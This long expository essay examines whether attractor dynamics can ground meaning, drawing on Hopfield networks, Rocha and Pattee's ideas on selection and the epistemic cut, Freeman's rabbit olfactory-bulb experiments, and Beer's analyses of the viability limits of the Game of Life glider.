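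The weights give a stronger reason to doubt that the network itself has made a mistake. Reversing every sign in a pattern leaves the product of any two of its entries unchanged, so a builder who had stored − − + + would have produced exactly the same network. A worked example from Harvey Mudd College shows this for three units, where a pattern and its opposite contribute identical weights. Someone who found the network without its records could calculate both stable states and both basins, but could not tell which state its builder had stored. If one of the two is the right answer, the network's history or its users must make it so, because its present dynamics treat them identically. (Theories that derive content from past selection appeal to history in just this way.)

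Even apart from mirror images, the lowest-energy states aren't always the correct ones. According to UC San Diego's notes, under some conditions the network still recalls its patterns even though states unrelated to any of those patterns have lower energy.

Networks that store several patterns also have stable states that mix them. Whether an unstored stable state is a fault or a useful generalisation depends on what the memory is for. Monash University's course notes call such patterns "inadvertently" stored, which only makes sense in relation to somebody's intentions. In *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (1983), Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer illustrate one kind with a network that stores a white Walter, a black Walter and a grey Harold, and may then also "remember" a grey Walter. They call this memory spurious, and in a register of individuals it would be.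 *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), however, describes unstored states that each represent a large group of similar stored ones. Someone who stored many slightly different drawings of a chair might be glad to get back a typical chair that was not among them.

### Rocha's case for selection

Trained attractor networks are the standard example of classifying with attractors. Rocha had them in mind when he argued in 1996 that von Foerster's eigenbehaviour could not account for meaning by itself. His argument has five steps.

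1. A dynamical system can sort inputs, because different inputs lead it to different attractors.
2. The sorting has survival value only if similar events in the world fall into the same basin.
3. The attractor landscape, meaning all the attractors with their basins, does not determine what any attractor stands for.
4. A system with a fixed structure has a fixed landscape, so it can acquire new ways of sorting only if its structure changes.
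5. Random change is not enough. Something has to select the changes that improve the sorting.

Rocha calls the result selected self-organisation: a system settles by its own dynamics, but selection shapes the landscape in which it settles.

Varela set aside chaotic systems because an observer could not see the effect of an encounter, but the second step gives a better reason. In a chaotic system, two almost identical inputs soon lead to very different states, so the system would separate similar events whether or not anyone was watching. The four-unit network, however, meets the second step only in a limited sense. It groups states that differ in few units, and these correspond to similar events only if something has translated events into suitable unit states. Hopfield acknowledges this, noting that for vision an earlier stage should already have extracted the relevant features.

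The mirror image supports the third step, since even the complete landscape of the four-unit network doesn't show which state its builder stored. Rocha treats the dynamics, the attractors and classification (the use of attractors to stand for things) as three levels, each needing a description that the level below does not provide. For instance, the update rule doesn't distinguish stable states from unstable ones.

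The transition to classification is harder than the transition to stability. The update rule doesn't refer to stability, but anyone with the rule and the weights can calculate every stable state. Further calculation won't show what those states stand for. Rocha partly acknowledges this when he says that the move to classification involves a more specific kind of emergence, because it relates the system to its environment.

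### Pattee's epistemic cut

For the third level, Rocha borrows an idea from the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee. An attractor can represent something outside the system only through a third thing, a system of representation, which Rocha's diagram shows as a question mark. The system of representation separates the knower from the known, a separation Pattee calls the epistemic cut.

Pattee (2001), in *The Physics of Symbols*, bases the idea on an argument about measurement by the mathematician John von Neumann. A physicist could treat a thermometer and the bath it sits in as a single system and calculate how the heat flows and the mercury rises. But to find the starting state of this larger system she would need another instrument, and if she included that as well she would need a third. Pattee further concludes that the physicist's description may be complete and correct, but it no longer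 contains a measurement, only mercury rising in glass. Likewise, if she describes a controller and the thing it controls as one system, the control "simply disappears into the dynamics".

The argument doesn't establish that only an observer can make a state stand for something. A physical description could omit function and still determine what the functions are, just as a list of the depth of every point in two lakes determines which lake is deeper even if it doesn't contain the word "deeper". Pattee says that the cut is necessary for knowledge and does not divide the world into two kinds of thing.

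He also puts the first knower very early in the history of life. *Life and Reference* quotes a criterion of his by which an observer is an organisation that constructs its own measuring devices and uses the results to survive, and the simplest natural case is a cell. The Hopfield network meets neither condition, because people build it and its survival doesn't depend on which state it settles into.

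Pattee says that different gene sequences have the same energy, so physical law does not favour one over another. The network's dynamics similarly do not favour + + − − over − − + +, so a user has to distinguish the two patterns by agreeing which unit is the sign. He thinks the cell adds machinery that reads the genes and builds different proteins from different sequences, and these proteins fold and act differently. This machinery is part of the cell, which makes it from its own genes.

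*Life and Reference* objects that the epistemic cut makes it hard to see how life could have evolved at all. Pattee concedes that the origin of the cut is still a mystery, because genes are useless without the machinery that reads them, and that machinery comes from genes. This leaves a serious gap in the history of life, but it gives no reason to think existing cells need an outside reader.

### Can a system do its own selecting?

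The fifth step of Rocha's argument is the most open to challenge. He writes that structural change leading to better classification "has only been achieved through some external influence". His two examples are artificial neural networks, which improve through an external learning procedure, and evolutionary algorithms, in which something external selects among random variations. He calls the first explicit control and the second implicit. But two examples don't show that a system could never select its own changes.

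The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had given a more general argument. While a network's weights are fixed, each state of its units determines the next by a fixed rule. If the network's activity also changes the weights, that rule changes too. But the units and weights together form a larger system, and the rule that determines how both change stays the same. Since no rule rewrites itself, Ashby denied that any machine could by itself change "from a bad way of behaving to a good", as Berrisford quotes him in *More on self-organisation varieties*. A machine S can appear to do so only when it is coupled to another machine x, and it is then self-organising within the whole, S + x.

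This seems right, but S and x could be parts of one organism, and Rocha allows for something similar. He says a neural network is not autonomous by itself, but that one could argue that the network and its learning algorithm together are. In *Selected Self-Organization and the Semiotics of Evolutionary Systems* (Rocha, 1998), he even describes learning as structural change under the system's own direct control.

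These remarks concede that whether selection is "external" depends on where the investigator draws the boundary, and a boundary around both parts puts the process of selection inside the system. So Rocha can't use the fifth step to show that every autonomous system needs an outside selector. But widening the boundary doesn't necessarily bring in the standard for what counts as an improvement. Backpropagation, the learning algorithm he mentions, adjusts weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and a target output, so if people supply the targets, they still decide what counts as an improvement.

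Hopfield and colleagues provide a harder test, because their "unlearning" procedure has no targets. They stored five memories in 32 units, started the network at random and let it settle. They then weakened whatever state it had reached by applying the learning rule in reverse at a hundredth of its usual strength, and repeated this many times. At first, some memories were about three times as easy to reach from a random start as others. After unlearning, the ratio fell to 1.4, and the network ended up in spurious states less often. This is partly because the states with the largest basins come up most often, so the procedure weakens them most.

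The unlearning procedure used no information about which states were spurious, so a fixed local rule, which could be built into the network, can improve a landscape without a teacher who judges each case. But the rule doesn't supply the standard for what counts as an improvement. Too much unlearning destroys the stored memories as well, and the researchers could call the earlier changes an improvement only because they knew which memories they had stored. Unlearning also can't separate a pattern from its mirror image. It changes each weight by the product of two units' states, which is the same for both patterns, so it weakens both equally however long it runs.

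Ashby also seems to suggest the opposite. Principia Cybernetica Web quotes him as saying that every machine "performs the corresponding act of selection" as it goes to equilibrium. In this sense, the four-unit network selects two states out of 16, and a marble selects the bottom of a bowl. If selection is this common, a system can easily do its own selecting, but we still need a reason to call one outcome better for it than another.

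Ashby's homeostat, a machine he built to model adaptation, came closer to having such a reason. In an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Jeffrey Goldstein attributes its behaviour to an upper level that randomly reorganised the lower one. The machine kept changing its connections until certain readings stayed within fixed limits. It contained both the process of selection and the standard, which was these limits, but Ashby had set them. An organism has some limits that exist because it dies outside them, not because anyone set them.

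Even then, Rocha would not locate the standard wholly in the organism. In *Syntactic Autonomy* (1998), he argues that selection acts on what a system's states bring about in the environment, not on the states themselves, and concludes that self-organising classifiers "are not semantically autonomous" and that meaning is not private to them. This counts against the claim that attractors alone determine what matters. It doesn't make significance observer-relative, since an environment can select without anyone watching. The environment doesn't set the standard alone either, because the same conditions can kill one organism and leave another unharmed. When a pond dries up, its fish die, but a seed buried in the mud may survive until it rains again.

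## Odour patterns in the rabbit's brain

The attractors of a Hopfield network depend on which patterns its builder stores. A rabbit instead learns from experience, for example that one smell is followed by water and another is not. The neurobiologist Walter Freeman, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent more than 30 years studying how brains recognise smells and other stimuli. He concluded that the brain forms its own attractors, one for each odour the animal has learned to tell apart, and that the activity an odour sets off depends more on the animal's experience than on the odour itself.

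### Sixty-four electrodes

Odour molecules excite receptor cells in the nose, whose fibres run to the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain. The bulb sends signals to the olfactory cortex, which passes signals on to many other parts of the brain. *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (Skarda and Freeman, 1987) described recordings from five rabbits, each with a square grid of 64 electrodes on the surface of its left bulb. The electrodes were half a millimetre apart, and the grid covered about a fifth of the bulb's surface. Such electrodes record an electroencephalogram (EEG), which rises and falls with the average excitation of thousands of nearby cells and doesn't show the firing of single cells.

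The rabbits were thirsty. Water came two seconds after one odour, and within a few trials the rabbits began to lick when they smelled it. Nothing followed a second odour, and they only sniffed at it. In each trial the researchers recorded three sniffs of ordinary air and three of the odour. A session had ten trials with each odour, or 120 sniffs in all, and each rabbit went through 18 sessions.

For each sniff, the researchers analysed 76 milliseconds of EEG, with a reading every two milliseconds. All 64 traces shared the same waveform, though it was larger at some electrodes than at others. The researchers broke the traces down into five basic waveforms and measured the size of each one at each electrode. Together with what the fitting and filtering had left over, this gave eight maps of 64 numbers for every sniff. When they tested all eight, only the map showing the size of the strongest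 shared waveform could sort the sniffs correctly by odour and by the rabbit's response.

Using this map, the researchers sorted the sniffs far better than chance in four of the rabbits. They couldn't sort the sniffs of the fifth, which had not learned to tell the odours apart. One rabbit is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if the pattern had something to do with recognising the odour.

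The result can be pictured as a grid of 64 lamps flickering in unison. The flicker is different at every sniff, even when the odour is the same, but the arrangement of bright and dim lamps identifies the odour. Skarda and Freeman found that the information identifying the odour was spread evenly over the grid, and concluded that every neuron in the bulb takes part in recognising every odour.

### Sawdust, banana, sawdust

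The patterns stayed the same as long as the training did. A new pattern appeared only when the researchers reinforced an odour by pairing it with something the rabbit wanted, such as water.

*The Physiology of Perception* (Freeman, 1991) illustrates the best-known result with contour maps from one rabbit. The rabbit first learned to associate the smell of sawdust with a particular reinforcement, and sawdust then consistently produced the same map. Next it learned to recognise the smell of banana, which produced a different map. When Freeman presented sawdust again, it produced a new map instead of the original one. Freeman argued that sawdust would always produce the same map if the stimulus determined the pattern.

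He also reports that the map for an odour "changes strikingly" when the reinforcement paired with it is altered. In the 1987 experiments, each of the four successful rabbits produced nine distinct patterns. Some were for the same odour at different stages of training, when it required different responses.

So the odour's chemistry does not determine the pattern by itself. It is tempting to conclude that the pattern follows what the odour means to the rabbit, but the results don't quite show this:

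| Comparison | Chemistry | What the odour signals | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same odour in later sessions, with the training unchanged | same | same | same |
| The same odour after its reinforcement changes | same | different | different |
| Sawdust before and after the rabbit learns banana | same | apparently the same | different |

In the last comparison, the sawdust pattern did not come back, although as far as Freeman's description goes, sawdust still signalled what it had before. This is a problem for the idea that the pattern stands for the odour's meaning. The rabbit's other learning had changed, which suggests that the pattern for each odour depends on all the odours the rabbit knows. Freeman says something similar, that each newly meaningful odour adds an attractor and slightly modifies all the others.

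Comparing two odours that both signal water would help, because their patterns should match if the pattern depends on meaning alone. Michael Corner and André Noest, in a commentary published with the 1987 article, asked whether the EEG could be used to tell such odours apart. They also suspected that the patterns carried information about the rabbit's response rather than the odour. Skarda and Freeman answered that the patterns were as closely related to the response as to the odour. But a rabbit about to lick may also breathe differently, and Sterrett, in *Follow your nose*, found that the activity of neurons in the mouse's olfactory bulb reflects how the animal is sniffing. Some of the activity that seems to reflect an odour's meaning could therefore reflect how the rabbit sniffs when it expects water.

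The size of the changes is also unclear. Freeman called them striking in 1991, but the 1987 article reports that the change between stages of training was only 7 per cent as large as the unexplained variation between sessions within a stage. The change may still be real, and the analysis did sort the sniffs, but two contour maps from a single rabbit make the effect look stronger than this figure does.

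### From one breath to the next

The attractors in Hopfield's network are always present, and an input only determines the network's starting state, whereas in Freeman's theory the learned attractors exist for only part of each breath.

1. Between sniffs, the bulb is irregularly active. It and the olfactory cortex excite each other but can't agree on a common rhythm, so neither comes to rest. If a surgeon cuts their connections to each other and to the rest of the brain, both fall silent. Freeman takes the irregular activity to be chaotic, meaning that fixed rules produce it although it looks random.
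2. When the rabbit breathes in, signals from the receptors surge into the bulb. The neurons there become more sensitive as they become more excited, so the activity feeds on itself until the bulb's old state is no longer stable. All the learned attractors then appear together.
3. The odour determines which attractor the bulb settles into. During training, neurons that the odour excited together strengthened their connections and formed what Freeman calls a nerve cell assembly, perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of the total. Because air swirls in the nose, each sniff excites a different selection of receptors, but excitement in any part of the assembly spreads to the rest. This puts the bulb in the basin of the attractor for that odour.
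4. The assembly draws in the whole bulb, which sends the resulting pattern to the cortex.
5. When the rabbit breathes out, the input falls and the learned attractors vanish. The bulb returns to its irregular background activity and can respond to the next sniff.

The second step is a bifurcation, in which a change in some quantity, here the strength of the input, alters which attractors a system has. Breathing in changes the rule f that takes each state x to the next, whereas a puff of air that knocks a candle flame from one basin into another changes x.

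Skarda and Freeman also wanted to explain how a rabbit learns a new smell. A Hopfield network given an unfamiliar input settles into one of the stable states it already has. They proposed that the bulb instead enters an extra chaotic state, an "I don't know" state, when an odour belongs to no learned basin. If reinforcement follows, the neurons are active enough to form new connections without settling into an old pattern. Without reinforcement, the rabbit gets used to the smell, which becomes part of the background.

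But they estimate that the bulb also fell into this state on about 40 per cent of sniffs of the test odours after training. If so, the learned attractors explain at most about 60 per cent of the sniffs they were meant to explain.

Skarda and Freeman objected that a Hopfield network stays in the state it reaches until somebody resets it. Ronald Rosenfeld, David Touretzky and colleagues replied that exhalation looks like the same kind of forced reset. Both descriptions seem right, depending on whether the system is taken to be the bulb or the whole rabbit. The reset comes from outside the bulb, but the rabbit produces it by breathing.

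### Did anyone observe the attractors?

The recordings show irregular activity between sniffs, a burst of more regular activity during a sniff, and a map that is much the same whenever the rabbit sniffs the same odour. The claims that this activity is chaotic and that the bursts are attractors are inferences from them.

The main direct evidence for chaos was an estimate of how many independent quantities are needed to describe the EEG of resting animals. Chaotic activity can look like noise, but describing it takes only a few such quantities, whereas noise requires a great many. Skarda and Freeman's preliminary estimates were between four and seven. Alan Garfinkel, who liked the theory, warned in his commentary that such calculations have pitfalls and recommended methods that reveal the shape of the attractor.

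Freeman published pictures of this kind in 1991. They look like loose coils of wire, whereas randomness would give scattered dots and a simple cycle would give a neat ring. But they came from a computer model of the olfactory system, which could produce longer bursts than a real one. Real bursts typically run at 40 cycles a second, so the 76 milliseconds that the researchers analysed contain about three cycles. It is hard to tell from three cycles whether a system is repeating itself, behaving chaotically or moving towards another state. Freeman described the learned attractors as regular cycles in 1987 and as chaotic in 1991.

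The model is a set of equations based on the anatomy of the bulb and cortex. With suitable settings, its output was statistically indistinguishable from the EEG of a resting animal. This shows that the proposed mechanism could produce such activity, but not that it does. The 1987 version treated each brain region as a single unit, so, as Corner and Noest pointed out, it couldn't produce the spatial patterns it was meant to explain. The later model produced a map for each simulated odour, and its old maps changed when it learned a new odour, as the rabbits' had.

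The repeated sniffs are better evidence for attractors. Each sniff begins from a different state and excites different receptors, yet the bulb still arrives at a similar map. A system with a basin of attraction behaves this way, but a system that averages its inputs would also give similar outputs for similar inputs, without having any attractors. A more telling experiment would be to push the bulb's activity off course in the middle of a burst and see whether it came back.

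Stephen Grossberg described a network without chaos that he and Gail Carpenter had proved could learn new patterns while keeping its old ones stable. Skarda and Freeman objected that real olfactory pathways could not carry the precise signals his network relied on, but admitted they had no proof that chaos was essential.

### What makes the odour matter

Even if Freeman is right that each learned odour has an attractor, it doesn't follow that the attractor makes the odour matter to the rabbit. The connections that produce the attractor grow stronger only when reinforcement causes the brainstem to release the chemical norepinephrine into the bulb. Water works as reinforcement because the rabbit is thirsty. So the attractor seems to result from the odour having mattered, and the rabbit's thirst has to explain why it mattered.

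Skarda and Freeman more or less agree. In their model, an attractor also governs an epileptic seizure in the olfactory system, but they call the seizure pathological because it disrupts the brain's regulation of the animal. They compare it to a storm, which organises itself but does nothing in order to survive. They thus judge attractors by whether they help keep the animal alive, a standard that doesn't come from the attractors themselves.

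### Why Freeman gave up "representation"

In *A Physiological Hypothesis of Perception* (1981), Freeman described the brain as an object that makes "representations of the outside world" within itself. By 1987 he and Skarda had concluded that the concept of representation was unnecessary for explaining the brain and behaviour. *Representations: Who Needs Them?* adds that biologists had seldom used the word, preferring terms such as "receptor field" and "command", which suggest a process rather than a symbol.

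Part of the argument is that dynamics can explain the rabbit's response to an odour without any comparison between the incoming smell and a stored copy. The odour puts the bulb in a basin, the bulb settles, and its activity changes the state of other parts of the brain until the rabbit licks. The other part is that the bulb's patterns differ from symbols. A computer program can carry out logical operations on a symbol only if the symbol keeps its identity from one use to the next, but the rabbit's pattern for sawdust is never exactly the same twice, and it changes when the rabbit learns the smell of banana.

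The computer scientist John Barnden objected that the rest of the brain might pick out whatever stays constant in the pattern and use that as a symbol. Skarda and Freeman replied that a symbol that varies with context can't serve the logical function that made the idea of symbols useful, so calling it a symbol would be misleading.

Their argument counts against fixed symbols, but a state can have content without keeping the same physical form. If a navy changes its signal code every week, a flag that meant "fever on board" last week may mean "short of coal" this week, and a captain can hoist it falsely in either week. The flags have meaning only if someone uses the current code book to read them. Freeman's results therefore don't rule out representation, but they leave open whether anything in the rabbit uses the bulb's pattern as a sign of sawdust.

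### The experimenter's map and the rabbit's

Donald Perkel, another commentator, asked how the rest of the brain identifies an odour from such changeable activity. Skarda and Freeman suggested that the pattern triggers a bifurcation in the cortex, which begins to select a response, but conceded that "we do not yet know how that is done".

According to Freeman, each fibre from the bulb branches to thousands of cells across the cortex, and each of those cells receives signals from thousands of cells in the bulb, so the layout of the bulb's pattern is lost on the way. He thinks only the part of the activity that all the fibres share gets through, because signals that arrive in step add up and the others tend to cancel. The cortex then produces a burst with its own waveform and map. Its response may well depend on the same differences that the bulb's contour map records, but it doesn't receive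 them as a map.

The researchers also chose their measure after trying eight sets of numbers and adjusting their filters to bring out whatever best matched the odours and the rabbits' behaviour. This is a sensible way to search for information, but it can make the match look better than it is unless the final measure is tested on fresh data. It also can't show that the rabbit uses the information. A mechanic can often tell which gear a car is in from the noise of the engine, but the noise doesn't drive the wheels. To show that the pattern matters to the rabbit, someone would have to alter it without changing the odour and see whether the rabbit still licked.

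In 2021, Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues reported tracking single neurons for several weeks in the piriform cortex of mice, the main part of the olfactory cortex. On any given day, they could identify the odour a mouse was smelling from the activity of these neurons. But the responses drifted, and a decoder trained on the first day did little better than chance after 32 days. Pairing an odour with a shock did not stop the drift, although daily exposure to an odour slowed it.

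If responses can drift without new training, the change in the sawdust pattern might be due to the passing of time rather than to learning the banana odour. Skarda and Freeman partly answer this, since they found that patterns in the bulb were stable while training stayed the same, and the drift was in the cortex. A stronger control would be a second group of rabbits that waited equally long but never learned the banana odour.

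Drift fits Freeman's view that the brain keeps no fixed picture of each odour. Barwich, Firestein and Dietrich (2024) also use olfaction to argue against fixed spatial maps as the general model of how the brain processes stimuli, and compare their alternative to the way a GPS device works out a route. But drift is a problem for any theory that identifies an odour's meaning with one pattern. If a mouse still responds to an odour as it did a month ago, either the rest of its brain has adjusted to the changes or the mouse relies on something the decoder did not detect.

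### Meaning without a history

Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that Giulio Tononi founded, gives the stimulus an even smaller role. According to William Mayner, Bjørn Juel and Tononi, a stimulus only triggers a meaning that the system's own causal structure already specifies. That structure is how the system's parts, singly and in combination, constrain its previous and next states. A state therefore has the same meaning whether a smell triggers it or it occurs in a dream. Freeman would agree that the brain produces the meaning rather than receiving it from the odour. But for him the meaning depends on what the animal has learned and is about to do, whereas in integrated information theory the animal's history matters only through the connections it has left in the brain. If two brains had the same structure and were in the same state, that state would mean the same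 in both, even if one of the animals had never smelled sawdust.

One objection is that the theory cannot account for mistakes. Suppose a synthetic chemical puts a rabbit's brain into exactly the state that sawdust does. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so the meaning is too, and nothing in the structure makes the state right about the sawdust and wrong about the chemical. A defender can reply that "meaning" here covers only what the experience is like for the rabbit, and that accuracy is a separate question about how the experience relates to the world. This position is consistent, but it means the theory is not an account of content, because a state with content must be able to be wrong.

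## The glider in the Game of Life and the limits of its survival

Varela's ring remains a ring whatever states its cells are in, unlike a rabbit, which dies if it never finds water. The glider, a pattern in the Game of Life, is almost as simple as the ring, but its surroundings can destroy it.

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an unlimited square grid. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells update at the same moment. An off cell switches on if exactly three of its neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. Five on cells in the arrangement below make a glider:

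```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps, the glider's original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. None of the five cells that were on at the start stays on through all four steps, so the glider is a moving pattern, like a wave, rather than a fixed set of cells.

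### A pattern that recurs without being an attractor

If a glider is alone on an unlimited grid, the grid as a whole never returns to an earlier state, because the glider is always somewhere new. Only the arrangement of cells around the glider's own position recurs. (If the edges of the grid join up, the whole grid does repeat. On a grid 20 cells square, the glider gets back to where it started after 80 steps.)

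An attractor must do more than recur, since the system also has to return to it after a small disturbance. Suppose that one extra cell is on, two rows below the middle of the glider's bottom row:

```
disturbed    one step later
. # .        . . .
. . #        # . #
# # #        . # #
. . .        # . #
. # .        . . .
```

Without the extra cell, the cell just below the middle of the bottom row would have three neighbours that are on and switch on. The extra cell gives it four, so it stays off, while the cells to its left and right now have three each and switch on. The resulting pattern looks the same upside down, and because the rules treat up and down alike, so will everything that develops from it. A lone glider can never re-form, because a glider does not look the same upside down.

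The glider therefore differs from a marble in a bowl, which returns to the bottom after a push and is still a marble wherever it rolls. The glider usually doesn't recover from a disturbance, and it can cease to exist.

### What a glider consists of

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has used the glider for two decades to examine Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. According to this theory, a living thing is a network of processes whose products keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings.

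Beer treats the rules of the Game of Life as a simple chemistry. Each process takes the present states of a cell and its eight neighbours as ingredients, and its product is the cell's next state. A process can switch a cell on, switch it off, keep it on or keep it off. One process depends on another if it uses the other's product as an ingredient at the next step.

The glider's five on cells develop as they should only if the cells next to them are off. Beer therefore counts these off cells as part of the glider and treats them as its boundary, rather like a cell membrane. By this definition, a glider has 22 cells, five on and 17 off.

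Processes at the edge also depend on cells outside the glider, whose states vary with where the glider is. Beer leaves those states unspecified. For example, an off cell at the edge with two on neighbours inside the glider will switch on if exactly one of its outside neighbours is on, and otherwise it will stay off.

The glider has two shapes, which alternate in the frames above. Each can face four ways and has a mirror image, so there are 16 configurations. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) gives the complete network for all of them, with 352 processes (22 for each configuration) and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes receive links but send none, and they do not belong to the closed part of the network. They involve cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves, which the paper compares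 to waste.

The links are also enough to reconstruct the glider's shape. Each process specifies how nine cells lie next to one another, and an algorithm can fit the processes together like pieces of a jigsaw. This produces the glider's 16 configurations, and the links between them show which can follow which. The resulting map is identical to one that Beer had already found by trying every possibility, which is good evidence that the network is complete.

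### Six ways to survive

In that earlier study, Beer looked at the 24 cells immediately around a glider. Each can be on or off, so there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. He tried all of them on both of the glider's shapes, which he calls the wedge and the rocket, and left the rest of the grid empty. The wedge perished in 99.57 per cent of cases and the rocket in 99.87 per cent.

He sorted the surroundings that a glider survives into six classes, with colours as labels:

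| Class | Change of shape | Number of surroundings | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | wedge to rocket | 8,320 | unchanged |
| Blue | wedge to wedge | 21,112 | unchanged |
| Brown | wedge to rocket | 8,192 | reversed |
| Orange | wedge to rocket | 34,816 | reversed |
| Grey | rocket to wedge | 15,456 | unchanged |
| Green | rocket to rocket | 7,040 | turned by a right angle |

Two surroundings belong to the same class if they change the same glider configuration into the same next configuration, allowing for rotations and mirror images. Brown and orange differ because they produce different mirror images of the rocket. The black and grey classes include empty surroundings, so they contain everything that has the same effect on the glider as empty space.

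The requirements of each class follow from the rules. For a brown transition, one particular off cell must stay off. It already has three on neighbours inside the glider, so it will switch on unless a certain cell outside the glider is also on, giving it four. Repeating this reasoning for every cell of the new glider gives the full list of surroundings that will produce it.

What happens to a glider depends on its current form as well as its surroundings. Any blue surroundings destroy a rocket, and 1,148 surroundings count as black for a wedge but grey for a rocket. A glider also changes its usual course only if cells are on in at least two separate places around it. Two gliders that meet in an otherwise empty grid touch on only one side, so neither can turn the other, though they can destroy each other or pass without effect.

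Beer calls the map of these transitions the glider's cognitive domain. Maturana and Varela used the term for all the interactions a self-producing system can take part in without losing its identity. They held that a system can know a state of its surroundings only by changing in response to it and surviving, so the glider cannot know surroundings that destroy it. Beer acknowledges that this use of "cognitive" is unusual and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. The neutral name seems better because the map shows only which changes the glider can survive.

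Beer's classes avoid a difficulty with Varela's ring, where other descriptions fitted the events the ring met as well as "odd sequence" did. Beer sorts surroundings only by what they do to the glider, so he doesn't need to choose a description of the outside world. For the same reason, the classes don't show that anything in the glider represents its surroundings. The 21,112 blue surroundings all have one particular cell on and another off, but Beer groups them by their effect on the glider.

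So far the glider has met one set of surroundings at a time, as if an experimenter had placed them there. In an actual run, the surroundings follow the same rules as the glider and respond to it. This is structural coupling in both directions, which Varela's ring lacked. A wedge survives 72,440 surroundings for one step. If the rest of the grid is empty and nobody interferes, it survives only 4,458 of these for a second step and 2,241 for more than ten steps. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer charted the possible changes of both the glider and its environment on small grids, and used them to work out every life a glider could have there.

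### Who decides when a system has died?

A glider moves into cells that were outside it, and the next states of those cells depend on cells further out. Beer and colleagues therefore add a second ring of 32 cells. With the glider's 22 cells and the 24 around them, this makes 78 cells, which have 2⁷⁸ possible configurations, or about 3 × 10²³.

Of these, 183,360,743,800,832 contain a central glider that persists to the next step, and 143,876,619,822,432,256 contain one that does not persist. The glider therefore survives in about 0.13 per cent of the configurations that contain one. The two groups together make up the glider's viability region, the set of states in which it still exists. The paper calls the first group the interior of the region and the second its boundary.

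The 0.13 per cent figure gives equal weight to every possible arrangement of the outer cells, and on average half of those cells are on. Most runs of the Game of Life soon become much emptier than that, and a glider in an empty grid lasts for ever, so the figure is not a glider's chance of surviving its next step.

Beer and colleagues call these limits intrinsic because they follow from the glider's own organisation. Most models of living things have extrinsic limits, which the modeller adds. For example, a programmer may specify that a simulated cell dies when its glucose falls below a certain level. Without that instruction, the simulation would keep running the cell below that level.

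In *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025) found little consistency in how cell models set such limits. Some track chemicals that indicate dying but never specify the level at which the cell is dead. In one model of *E. coli*, the bacterium dies when a hole in its membrane exceeds a critical size. Experimenters have a similar problem because they measure signs of death rather than death itself. Biologists once thought that a cell could not recover once the outer membranes of its mitochondria became porous, but later work showed that it can if enough mitochondria survive.

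A simulated cell may touch an extrinsic limit and then move back to safety. A glider cannot return from its intrinsic limit, because a configuration belongs to that boundary only if the glider will be gone at the next step. Extrinsic limits also usually apply to a fixed list of what Ashby called essential variables, such as temperature or blood sugar. Which grid cells are essential to a glider changes from one transition to the next, and some lie outside the glider.

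### When the path to a stable state is fatal

*Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) extends the derivation to cellular automata with larger neighbourhoods and to a continuous version. Nobody can yet derive the intrinsic limits of a real cell, so McShaffrey and Beer have also used a method they call viability space decomposition to study what follows once a modeller has set the limits.

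Their work shows why attractors alone do not determine what survives. Suppose a patient's body would return to its normal temperature after a fever. If the fever goes too high first, the patient dies before the temperature can come down. The attractor is well within the limits of survival, but some paths towards it cross those limits. An attractor can also lie outside the limits, in which case the system dies if it moves towards that attractor and crosses them.

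In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) divide the states that lead to an attractor into those from which the system reaches it alive and those from which it dies on the way. To find the dividing line, they take the paths that just touch a limit and then continue safely to the attractor, and trace them backwards in time. They call the result a mortality manifold. When there are several cells, further dividing lines separate the states by which cell dies first and whether the survivors later die too.

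One of their examples has two simulated cells, each of which lives as long as the concentration of one chemical stays between 0.1 and 10. Each cell affects how fast the other makes its chemical. Together they can settle into a steady state in which both live. If the first cell dies, the second may still reach a steady state alone. But the first has no stable state without the second, so if the second dies, the first almost always crosses one of its limits and dies too.

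The second cell's death therefore greatly affects the first, and the analysis shows exactly how. But the modellers chose the limits of 0.1 and 10. With other limits, different events would have been fatal under the same equations.

### Three kinds of fragility

The glider's survival has limits because it can break up. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) use the glider to distinguish three kinds of fragility that make up precariousness. Roughly, a system is systemically fragile if the whole can disintegrate into the medium it came from, processually fragile if its individual processes would stop without the others, and thermodynamically fragile if it would run down without a supply of energy or matter. They argue that each kind depends on which aspects of a system are built into its definition and which emerge from its activity and so need continual upkeep.

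Conway built only the grid and the rules into the Game of Life. A glider is systemically fragile because it can disintegrate while these remain. Its processes are fragile too, because a cell switches on only if three of its neighbours are on, and in an otherwise empty grid those neighbours must be part of the glider.

Thermodynamic fragility is harder to find in the Game of Life. An on cell without neighbours switches off at the next step, which looks a little like decay, but the grid needs no fuel to keep running. Other patterns can destroy a glider or turn it round, but it never needs to find food or anything else, so it is safest in an empty grid, where a bacterium would starve.

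### Can a system sense its own limits?

Di Paolo's account of adaptivity requires a system to respond differently depending on whether it is moving toward or away from its limits. Beer and colleagues object that their glider cannot detect where its limits are. In a single step, only the 24 cells next to it can affect it, but whether it persists also depends on the second ring of cells around it.

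For example, the glider in the first frame above, with empty cells all around it, perishes by Beer's definition if there is a row of three on cells in the second ring, three rows below its bottom row. At the next step, the glider's five on cells take up their usual positions, but the three outside cells switch on a cell that should be part of its off boundary. Without those three cells, the glider would have persisted, although its own state and immediate surroundings were exactly the same.

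This shows that a system can have definite limits without being able to detect them, though other systems may still be able to act to avoid theirs. Beer and colleagues point out that a system can stay viable by sensing something that usually accompanies danger, although such behaviour may be more fragile. For example, people eat when they are hungry, without measuring their blood sugar.

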